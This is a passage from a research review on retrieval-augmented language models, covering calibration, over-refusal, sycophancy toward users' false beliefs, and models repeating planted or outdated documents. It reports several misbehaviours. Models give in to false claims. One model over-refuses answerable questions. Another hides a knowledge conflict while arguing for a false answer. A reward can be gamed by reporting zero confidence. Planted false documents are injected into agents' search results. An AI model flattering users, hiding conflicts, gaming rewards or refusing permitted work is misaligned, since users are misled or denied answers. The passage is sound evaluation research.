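| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9 points |
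| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7 points |

The last three models are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4-mini's calibration error is more than twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some models are much better than others at judging their own search results. Lee and colleagues did not test the models without search, so we can't tell from these figures whether search made calibration better or worse. They also chose questions that were hard to answer by searching directly, and models are probably better calibrated on easier ones.

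### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how irrelevant passages affect calibration in Llama and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. They first asked each question repeatedly without passages to find out what the model already knew. Then they supplied either ten irrelevant passages, chosen to resemble the question, or nine irrelevant passages and one that contained the answer. The table shows Brier scores for two of their nine confidence measures.

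| Model and language | How they measured confidence | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | Agreement among 16 answers | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Llama, English | Confidence the model stated | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, Chinese | Agreement among 16 answers | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, Chinese | Confidence the model stated | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

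Calibration improved sharply on the agreement measures when one of the ten passages was relevant and worsened when none were. Zhou and colleagues rely mainly on these measures, which generally performed best, and conclude that irrelevant passages make models strongly overconfident.

When Zhou and colleagues instead asked the models to state their confidence, the Brier score was better with ten irrelevant passages than with none, for all four prompts and in both languages. The models may have stated less confidence when the passages didn't help, as the optimistic view predicts. The scores were also very poor to begin with, which left plenty of room for improvement. Whether irrelevant passages harm calibration therefore depends on how researchers measure it, and stated confidence is the measure closest to what a user sees.

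Irrelevant passages reduced accuracy, even on questions that the models could answer reliably without help. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an answer, it was right 41.1% of the time with no passages, 16.8% with ten irrelevant ones and 86.3% when one of the ten was relevant. Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement in the Brier score with a relevant passage. A model whose confidence in every answer equaled its overall accuracy would score 0.24 at 41.1% accuracy and 0.12 at 86.3%.

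Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, always supplied a passage containing the answer and then added two unhelpful ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Passages supporting a false answer worsened calibration the most. Although the evidence now conflicted, the models' average confidence stayed close to what it had been with the good passage alone. When the extra passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose. These models stated their confidence as a percentage, so the problem isn't confined to hidden measures such as agreement among answers. The results do not directly contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who compared against supplying no passages at all.

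With ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, all four models in the NOVA tests had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4. ECE varied widely by question set, from 0.17 to 0.27 on one set of yes-or-no questions and from 0.57 to 0.76 on another set that requires several steps. NOVA didn't test the models without retrieval, so these poor scores don't show that retrieval caused the problem.

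Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran a similar test in medicine. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, and derived confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the options. Irrelevant documents worsened calibration in the Phi and Qwen models. The effect of documents containing the answer is less clear, because the paper's text contradicts one of its tables on whether they improved calibration on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

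### Hedging in words

Few people see a percentage beside an AI answer, so wording matters more in practice. Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* pairs each of 500 questions with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one. A well-calibrated model should hedge more when the sources are ambiguous. The test also measures two things about the hedges themselves:

hedge precision = hedged answers that are wrong ÷ all hedged answers

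hedge recall = wrong answers that contain a hedge ÷ all wrong answers

The BLUFF-1000 study found that none of the seven models it tested adjusted its wording properly to the quality of the sources, though its abstract calls the results "initial indications" and "not definitive". The models are also old. The project's code page, *BLUFF-1000 Benchmark* (2025), lists GPT-4o, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemini.

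However, low hedge precision is not always a fault. Suppose a model uses "probably" to mean an 80% chance of being right, and 80% of those answers are right. Its hedges are perfectly calibrated, but its hedge precision is only 20%. The comparison between clear and ambiguous sources is a better test because it measures whether the wording changes with the evidence.

### Why refusing more often is not the same as being calibrated

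Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy across the full range of confidence levels. A model that declines to answer when the documents don't help can look well calibrated, but refusing is only a yes-or-no decision. A model could refuse half of all questions at random and be no better calibrated on the rest. It is also possible to answer every question and be perfectly calibrated, provided the model states low confidence in its guesses.

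Zhou and colleagues measured *over-refusal*, the share of questions a model could have answered but refused. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0% with no passages, 35.5% with ten irrelevant passages and 0% when one of the ten was relevant. The irrelevant passages led the model to refuse questions it had answered correctly without them.

Whether this is a fault depends on the instructions. If a hospital tells its model to answer only from the policy store, the model should decline when the store has no answer, even if it learned one in training. For a general question such as the date of the first cell phone call, "I don't know" would be misleading when the model can answer from its training.

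The researchers then trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B to refuse or answer in different circumstances. The table shows how four of them did when given ten irrelevant passages. "Handled correctly" includes right answers and justified refusals.

| Version | Refused | Over-refusal | Handled correctly | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
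| Trained without passages to refuse what it doesn't know | 71.7% | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
| Trained with irrelevant passages to refuse what it doesn't know | 42.3% | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
| Trained with relevant and irrelevant passages to answer every question | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

The version that refused most often had the worst Brier score, and the version that never refused had the best. A third version, trained to refuse when given irrelevant passages, was the most useful because it handled the most questions correctly.

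Refusal rates are limited evidence of honesty. In the FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus with search declined a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly than it did without search. Some of those refusals may have been honest caution, but the model may also have declined questions it could have answered without the search results.

A system can reduce over-refusal by checking what the model knows before it relies on the passages. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without passages and let the model answer from its own knowledge when that seemed sufficient. With ten irrelevant passages, over-refusal was 28.2%, compared with 77.0% when the system refused below a confidence threshold. The share of questions handled correctly rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

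### Training models to judge their evidence

Developers can train models directly for calibration. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote three rules for NOVA: ignore irrelevant passages, use parametric knowledge when no passage helps, and do the same when passages contradict each other. They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses that followed the rules and whose confidence closely matched their accuracy.

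The paper reports that this improved ECE by "10.9%" in-domain and "8.0%" out-of-domain. Both figures are percentage points. Average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296 in-domain and from 0.277 to 0.198 out-of-domain, a drop of a little over a quarter each time. The label "out-of-domain" overstates how different the second test was, since the change was giving the models five passages per question instead of three. In a more demanding test with passages from a real search tool, average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

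Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, achieved roughly half the improvement in average ECE that training did, reducing it to about 0.35. But it lowered average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.64, while training raised it to 0.73. The prompt brought confidence closer to accuracy overall, but only training made confidence a better guide to which answers were right. Even after training, average ECE in the main test remained above 0.25, a level Liu, Wang and colleagues treat as unsatisfactory.

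The rule for contradictions can also lead to a wrong answer when a current page is right but an old page and the model's parametric knowledge are both wrong, because the model falls back on that knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may lower confidence without correcting the answer.

Training can also go wrong if the reward is badly designed. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tried was

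reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Here the outcome is again 1 or 0, and the subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, the same as a right answer with zero confidence, so a model can avoid any penalty by answering badly and reporting zero confidence. On Natural Questions, this reward made the 3B model much more honest about its certainty but much less useful, cutting its ECE from 0.53 to 0.09 and its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. A second reward always gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. It reduced ECE only to 0.30, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%.

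Jang and colleagues focused instead on the reader's decision. Their system, CalibRAG, retrieves 20 documents and uses a separate forecasting model to estimate, for each one, how likely a user is to reach the right answer with its help. It writes its guidance from the document with the highest estimate and shows the user that estimate as its confidence. If no estimate reaches 50%, the system can rewrite the query and search again.

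On HotpotQA, CalibRAG's ECE was 0.106, compared with 0.248 and 0.477 for two systems that rank documents by relevance. The comparison favored CalibRAG because Jang and colleagues treated the other systems' relevance scores as confidence, which those scores aren't designed to measure. CalibRAG also led to more correct answers, 42.4% compared with 38.5% and 35.0%. But the "user" in these tests was a language model, so they can't show whether people would make better decisions if they saw the forecast.

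## Does retrieval make models less sycophantic?

When researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, models give in to a user's false belief less often, but some still do. When models search for themselves, results vary widely, because the user's mistake changes what some of them search for.

### When the right answer is already in the prompt

The largest test, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), put 500 health questions to five open-weight models. For each question, another model wrote a plausible false claim, and a physician confirmed that it was false. A simulated user then asserted the claim, either along with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered. The study also varied the user's stated profession and evidence, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

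In half the trials, the model's instructions also contained the right answer, labeled as verified. The table shows how often the models adopted the false claim.

| When the user made the claim | Without the verified answer | With the verified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Along with the question | 3.73% | 1.34% |
| After the model had answered correctly | 7.80% | 6.30% |

The first row probably overstates the effect on sycophancy. Ping and colleagues counted any wrong answer that matched the user's claim as sycophantic, without checking whether the model would have answered correctly without that claim. Some of the improvement may have come from the verified answer supplying facts the model didn't know.

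The second row probably understates how much the verified answer helps models resist challenges. It covers only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, and the verified answer raised the share of such conversations from 83.4% to 96.6%. The added conversations involve questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, and it may also be easier to sway on those questions. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of giving in to a challenge were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

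Most of the practical benefit still came from better first answers. Out of 100 conversations in which the models were challenged, they answered correctly and stood by their answer in about 77 without the verified answer and 91 with it. The number in which they abandoned a correct answer hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.1.

This test also simulated perfect retrieval. The model had one short, correct text, labeled as reliable in its instructions, with no irrelevant or conflicting pages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B still gave up a correct answer in 12.0% of challenges, compared with 0.25% for GPT-OSS-120B. Models did worst on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk. With the verified answer in the prompt, they adopted the false claim in 13.7% of trials on these questions, compared with 3.8% across all questions.

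Retrieved evidence protects models less against sycophancy when it takes more work to use. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models up to 3,000 words of passages that contained the answer to a difficult question. In some trials, a user also claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The user's message cut accuracy by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron, an open-weight model, and by 12.6 points for gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss abandoned a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's error, so some of its lost accuracy came from excess caution rather than agreement.

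### Why documents might help only partly

A model that is unsure of its answer has more reason to listen to the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of their answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. If every attempt gives 1973, H is 0. If half give 1973 and half give 1983, H is 1. The researchers then offered the model a new, wrong option and asked it to choose between that and its original answer.

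Models switched answers more often when their earlier answers had varied. The average increase ranged from 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points across four subjects. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it had always given the same answer and 21.9% of the time when it had not. If a retrieved page makes a model more confident in the right answer, it should therefore make the model harder to sway, but Guo and colleagues did not test this with documents.

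Even when a model was certain, giving the same answer every time, it switched in 10.1% to 29.0% of cases on average, depending on the subject. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy", but the label may be too strong, because their standard prompt only asked the model to consider an option it had not seen before, without saying that the user believed it. Switching rates generally rose, however, when the prompt attributed the new option to an expert.

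### When the user brings the sources

Users can also supply their own evidence. Ping and colleagues had some of their simulated users cite an invented journal article, or claim the support of several experts and invented clinical guidelines. When the false claim came with the question, the rate at which models accepted it rose from 1.99% with no source to 2.53% with one and 3.08% with several. When the claim challenged an earlier answer, the rate fell from 8.69% to 6.63% and 5.67%.

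The researchers suggest that a model has more chance to examine the evidence when it has already answered the question. In the written reasoning of two of the models, 24.1% of sentences assessed the user or the evidence when fake sources came in a challenge to the model's answer, compared with 18.2% when they came with the question.

The wording of the challenges could also explain the fall. Challenges without evidence were phrased as a question about whether the model was sure of its previous answer, while those with evidence were phrased as a request to reconsider. When sentences about the previous answer made up more than 40% of the model's reasoning after a challenge, it gave in about 77% of the time, compared with under 2% when there were few such sentences. Qwen2.5-72B also went against the pattern, giving in to 7.9% of challenges with no source and 12.6% of those with one.

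### Sycophancy as a kind of in-context updating

Researchers have usually explained sycophancy as a result of training models to win people's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose that much of it comes from in-context updating, a model's general tendency to adjust its answers to the text it is given. On this account, the same process that lets a model learn from a retrieved page also leads it to adopt a user's mistake when it gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

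The experiment tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. In different versions, they attributed this endorsement to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. They also had a lookup tool return the wrong option directly to the model.

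Models followed the false claim more often when it came from a credible source or the lookup tool than when it was the user's belief. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

To test whether models were trying to please the reader, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models keep the right answer to themselves and tell the user something else. Training for approval could still have created the habit, because a habit learned that way could persist even when the user won't see the answer. Models also followed an unsupported claim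 somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend of the user.

Two other papers fit the updating account. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user names, and finds that the named answer accounts for almost all of the combined effect on short factual questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that a model represents a user's opinion several layers before it retrieves its answer, and that the opinion then biases what it retrieves.

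If the account is right, a model that resists users may also resist good evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, and then the user or the source suggested the correct option. Opus 5 adopted the correct option in 21% of cases when the user suggested it and in 27% when a credible source did. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

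These rates measure how readily each model changes its answer, not how often it follows false claims, because the suggestion was correct in half of the cases. Opus 5's rate of 27% means it accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, even if it rejected every false one. It looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many correct suggestions. Similarly, instructions not to defer to the user made models less responsive even to credible sources.

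Except in the lookup test, the "source" was one sentence in the user's message, such as a statement that a textbook gives a certain answer, so the model had no document to read. These results therefore show how much weight models give to the mention of authority. A retrieved page would also contain details and reasoning that could make a false claim more convincing or easier to reject.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

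Sycophancy and updating from other sources can rise and fall together without sharing a cause. To test for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and removed them to see whether that updating changed too.

They began with 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model is less likely to give that response:

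change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers ran a similar calculation on ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. Of the model's billions of weights, they then set the 1,000 highest-scoring unprotected ones to zero. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source.

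After the change, Llama gave in to users 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, on new questions with the same kinds of pressure. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had no effect. Scores on most general tests stayed close to their original values, so the change had not simply damaged the model.

The models also updated less in response to credible sources. The next table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, measured as the change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer.

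| Claim added to the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Credible source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Credible source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the change cut the effect of users' false claims by 35% and the effect of correct claims from credible sources by 53%, so the model lost more useful updating than sycophancy. In Qwen, it cut them by 42% and 25%. The two behaviours are connected in both models, but Qwen's results suggest that developers could reduce sycophancy without losing as much useful updating.

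The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, and between 30% and 39% of the weights it picked matched those picked for sycophancy. When they repeated the original sycophancy selection with fresh examples, about 70% of the weights matched in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap would have fallen short of 100% even if the two behaviours used identical weights. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%. Sycophancy and updating therefore rely on some of the same weights, but not all. The researchers could not run this test on the commercial models, whose weights are private, and they found no consistent evidence that the same weights support flattery or excessive praise.

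### When the model does its own searching

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what evidence the model would see. A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open, so a user's mistaken belief can affect which evidence it finds as well as how it answers.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of very short documents about fictional people and events, so models could not know the answers from training. For each question, three first-hand records from the time of the events supported the correct answer, and three later records supported a wrong one. A model could search or open documents up to eight times in total.

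The researchers gave each model 200 questions and ran each question twice. In one run, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong person as the likely answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. In the table, "opposing" documents are those that support the correct answer, and the arrows run from no stated belief to a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned an opposing document | Model opened one | Gave the user's answer after opening one |
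|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No detected effect | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% |
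| Claude Opus 5 | No detected effect | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% |

The models failed at different stages. Luna and Sol mostly stopped finding the opposing documents. Luna included the name of the user's candidate in 14% of its queries when the user stated no belief and in 79% when the user named the wrong person. Sol almost always answered correctly if it opened an opposing document, but it opened one in only a third of the trials. Qwen3-Next still found most of the opposing documents but often left them unopened. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened them and sometimes gave the user's answer anyway. Even when the user stated no belief, MiniMax gave the wrong candidate after opening an opposing document in 23% of trials.

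These experiments probably make the search problem look worse than it would be on the web. The search tool matched keywords, so a query with the wrong person's name tended to return documents naming that person. A modern search engine might also return a page that corrects the mistake. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a biased search from the mechanical effect of repeating the user's words. They also can't tell whether models were being sycophantic, were trusting the user as a source, or were favouring a hypothesis once they had one. A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by up to 30.5 points, as we would expect if models treat the user's belief as evidence.

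Commercial chatbots with live web search can also fail to correct a user's false premise. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on questions about recent BBC stories. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the question contained a subtle false premise, such as a user might introduce by misremembering a story. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. These results show that live search doesn't reliably correct a user's mistake, but they don't show whether the same chatbots would have done better or worse on these questions without it.

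### The order of the results

Things other than a user's belief can also steer a search. In a separate experiment without any user belief, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They then swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Models could search or open a document only three times in total, which was enough to search once and read both.

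Putting the wrong document first made models more likely to give the wrong answer. Leaving out one model with too many missing responses, the increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax. It was 26.0 points for Opus 5, which a user's wrong belief had not affected. Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of the 200 trials that listed the wrong one first. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 trials and in 43% of the others. MiniMax and Sol, the two models most affected by the order, usually opened the right document (in 181 and 193 trials), but still gave the wrong answer in 66% and 69% of those trials.

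When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This suggests that order matters more when a model has to search for and open documents than when it receives all the evidence at once. The comparison isn't exact, because the full set contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the first page of search results was evenly split.

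Finding more pages may not help if the model doesn't read them. Pagadala and colleagues gave search agents a wrong guess and then increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20. The agents found the right document 8.6 percentage points more often, but their accuracy rose by only about half a point. In a smaller test on about 25 questions, agents often didn't open the right page even when it was the first result. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with putting in an unhelpful passage.

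### Why the results differ

The in-context updating account, in which a model weighs the user's claim against whatever else is in its prompt, explains most of the apparent disagreement between these studies. Ping and colleagues always supplied a text that contradicted the user, and sycophancy fell. Shapira and colleagues supplied sources that endorsed wrong answers, and models followed those sources even more readily than they followed users. In the experiments by Xiao and Yu, the model saw whichever kind of text its own searches returned, and for some models the user's belief determined those searches.

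Retrieval can make the same model more or less sycophantic. If someone insists that the first cell phone call was in 1983 and the model reads a page that dates it to 1973, it will probably correct them. If it searches for "first cell phone call 1983", it may find pages about the start of commercial service that year, take them as confirmation, and repeat the user's mistake with a citation.

Sonnet 5 shows how a model can defer to users and still benefit from search. In the multiple-choice test, where it had no documents, it adopted 78% of users' suggestions, but when it could search, a user's wrong belief had no detectable effect on it. The updating account offers an explanation, since Sonnet 5 follows credible sources even more readily than it follows users, and its searches kept finding documents that contradicted the user. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different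 questions and the user in the search test admitted to being unsure.

One result from Shapira and colleagues fits less well. Credible sources were also more persuasive than the user's belief when used to challenge an earlier answer, but in the medical trials, invented sources made challenges less effective. An invented journal may give a model something specific to doubt, unlike "a standard textbook". The medical challenges were also worded differently, which could explain the result.

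Instructions can improve some searches. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy after a wrong suggestion rose by 30.0 points for Luna, 40.0 for Sol and 30.1 for GLM-5. GLM-5 had already been opening the opposing documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. A developer could also leave the user's guess out of the first search, although none of these studies tried that.

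No study has yet run the most direct test, which would take questions that a model answers correctly without search, add a user's false belief, and compare the same model with live search on and off. The medical trials come closest, but they gave the model a verified answer instead of having it search. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, and Luna and Opus 5 differed too much to assume that a new model will behave like either.

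## What happens when the retrieved sources are wrong?

Models often repeat false claims from a retrieved document, even on questions they answer correctly without it. In May 2024, Google's AI search advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to two retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article. They argue that the model had enough knowledge to reject both, but its answers showed no sign of that knowledge.

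### When a document contradicts what the model knows

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of such knowledge conflicts. It gave models documents, many of them altered to contain an error, and compared the models' answers with those they gave without a document. The table covers questions on which either the document or the model's original answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Model right, document wrong: kept its own answer | Model right, document wrong: followed the document | Model wrong, document right: followed the document |
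|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

When the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave up 67.3% of its right answers, counting those it replaced with an answer that wasn't the document's either. The same readiness to follow documents corrected 90.3% of its errors when the document was right. Whether documents help overall therefore depends on how often each case occurs. GPT-4o would break even if there were about three conflicts in which the document was right for every four in which the model was right. Claude Opus would break even with about two for every four.

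Those models are old, but newer ones can do worse if the prompt favours the document. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) took 3,629 questions about news events and had a Gemini model write three passages for each: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and one that did not contain the answer. They also asked each model the questions without a passage, to find out what it already knew.

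They then compared two prompts. In *Baseline*, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In *Verify*, they told it to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat the passage as the main basis for its answer. In the table, the arrows run from *Baseline* to *Verify*, and "before" and "after" refer to the date when the model's knowledge ends.

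| Model | Events | False passage: gave the false answer | True passage: gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Before | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | Before | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | After | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini | After | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

For events that the models could have learned about in training, the instruction to check the passage made them repeat more false answers. Asked whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage. It did so again under Baseline with a passage that named Julián Castro, but under Verify it answered Castro. A well-written false story can pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the prompt then gives it priority.

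Verify also made models decline questions that a true passage answered. Nearly all the right answers GPT-5.1 lost on these questions became refusals.

Telling the model to prioritize the passage seems to have done more harm than telling it to check the passage. On 902 questions about later events, o4-mini gave the false answer 82.3% of the time under Baseline and 97.3% when Lai and Huang told it to prioritize the passage without checking it. Under Verify, which combined both instructions, the rate was 95.6%. The prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

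The models had little reason to reject a plausible story about later events, because they could answer at most 10% of those questions without a passage, and the purpose of retrieval is to supply what a model doesn't know. The high rates for those events show that a model can't recognise a competent fabrication from its text alone. The failures on earlier events are harder to excuse, because the models often had the right answer.

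Lai and Huang also tested whether o4-mini would disclose the conflict. They selected 31 questions that it had answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but not under Verify. They then asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage, and answer. In 27 cases it gave the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or flagging a conflict, and some of its longer responses argued for the false claim. The sample is small and was chosen from known failures of a 2025 model. Still, leaving out a conflict that the model could have reported is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy.

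### Authority, format and timing

Lai and Huang's passages had no named source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether the apparent source matters to deep-research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents supporting it, and inserted these into the agents' search results instead of publishing them. They tested two open-source agents, each with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research.

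None of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when the agents had one document. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents. The table shows the rate for each kind of document when the agents had three of that kind.

| Documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
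| Papers, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog posts, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

It is reasonable to give less weight to a document from a weak institution, and Gemini did this much more than the open-source agents. Those agents responded more to format than to institution, though format is poor evidence that a document is true. Changing a paper into a social media post reduced adoption by 23.5 percentage points, while changing the institution from high to low authority reduced it by 14.8.

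Timing mattered most. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received them just before writing. An agent that reads a false document early can still find evidence against it during its research. The documents' rank in the search results made almost no difference, although order had a large effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where agents could open very few documents.

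The models could recognise the documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including all three behind the open-source agents, had each classed it as misleading. During a long research task, the same models adopted the claims anyway. Telling one of the agents to corroborate important claims reduced adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Doing both worked best for two of the models, reducing the rate to as low as 15%, but left the third at 62%.

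These rates apply once an agent has false documents in its search results, and don't measure how often it would find them on its own. Gemini's figures are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues had to supply its documents through a feature for adding local sources, which an agent might reasonably give more weight. With only one document, Gemini's rate was 27%.

A model might also give a claim extra authority because it arrives in a tool result, the special type of message that usually carries search results. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code assigned to a made-up item and let it abstain. The model repeated a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result gave it, and in 0 of 22 when an earlier assistant message did. Four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

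In a third experiment, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and varied which of them contained the wrong code. The model repeated the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. This changed the interpretation, since a claim didn't need to arrive through a tool to be accepted, and presenting it as a record the model should consult was enough.

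Opus 5 had no evidence against the wrong code, so repeating it was not unreasonable, and the experiment used a single artificial task. In one variation that is still relevant to real systems, Bronder added notes to the tool result, including one that marked its contents as unchecked. The model still repeated the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, but the notes made it more cautious about correct codes, which it used in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never repeated a wrong code, though checking a claim on the open web is much harder than looking up a code.

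### Documents that used to be right

A document can mislead without anyone having falsified it. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. A page that explained the doctrine accurately in 2020 now misstates the law. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly without documents, added one outdated document, and measured

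poisoning rate = right answers that became wrong ÷ right answers without the document

When the prompt gave the document and its year but no instruction to follow it, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt said to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The lower rates are more worrying because nothing in the prompt asked the models to abandon what they knew, whereas the higher rates partly reflect instruction-following.

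With the instruction, rates across four open models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine.

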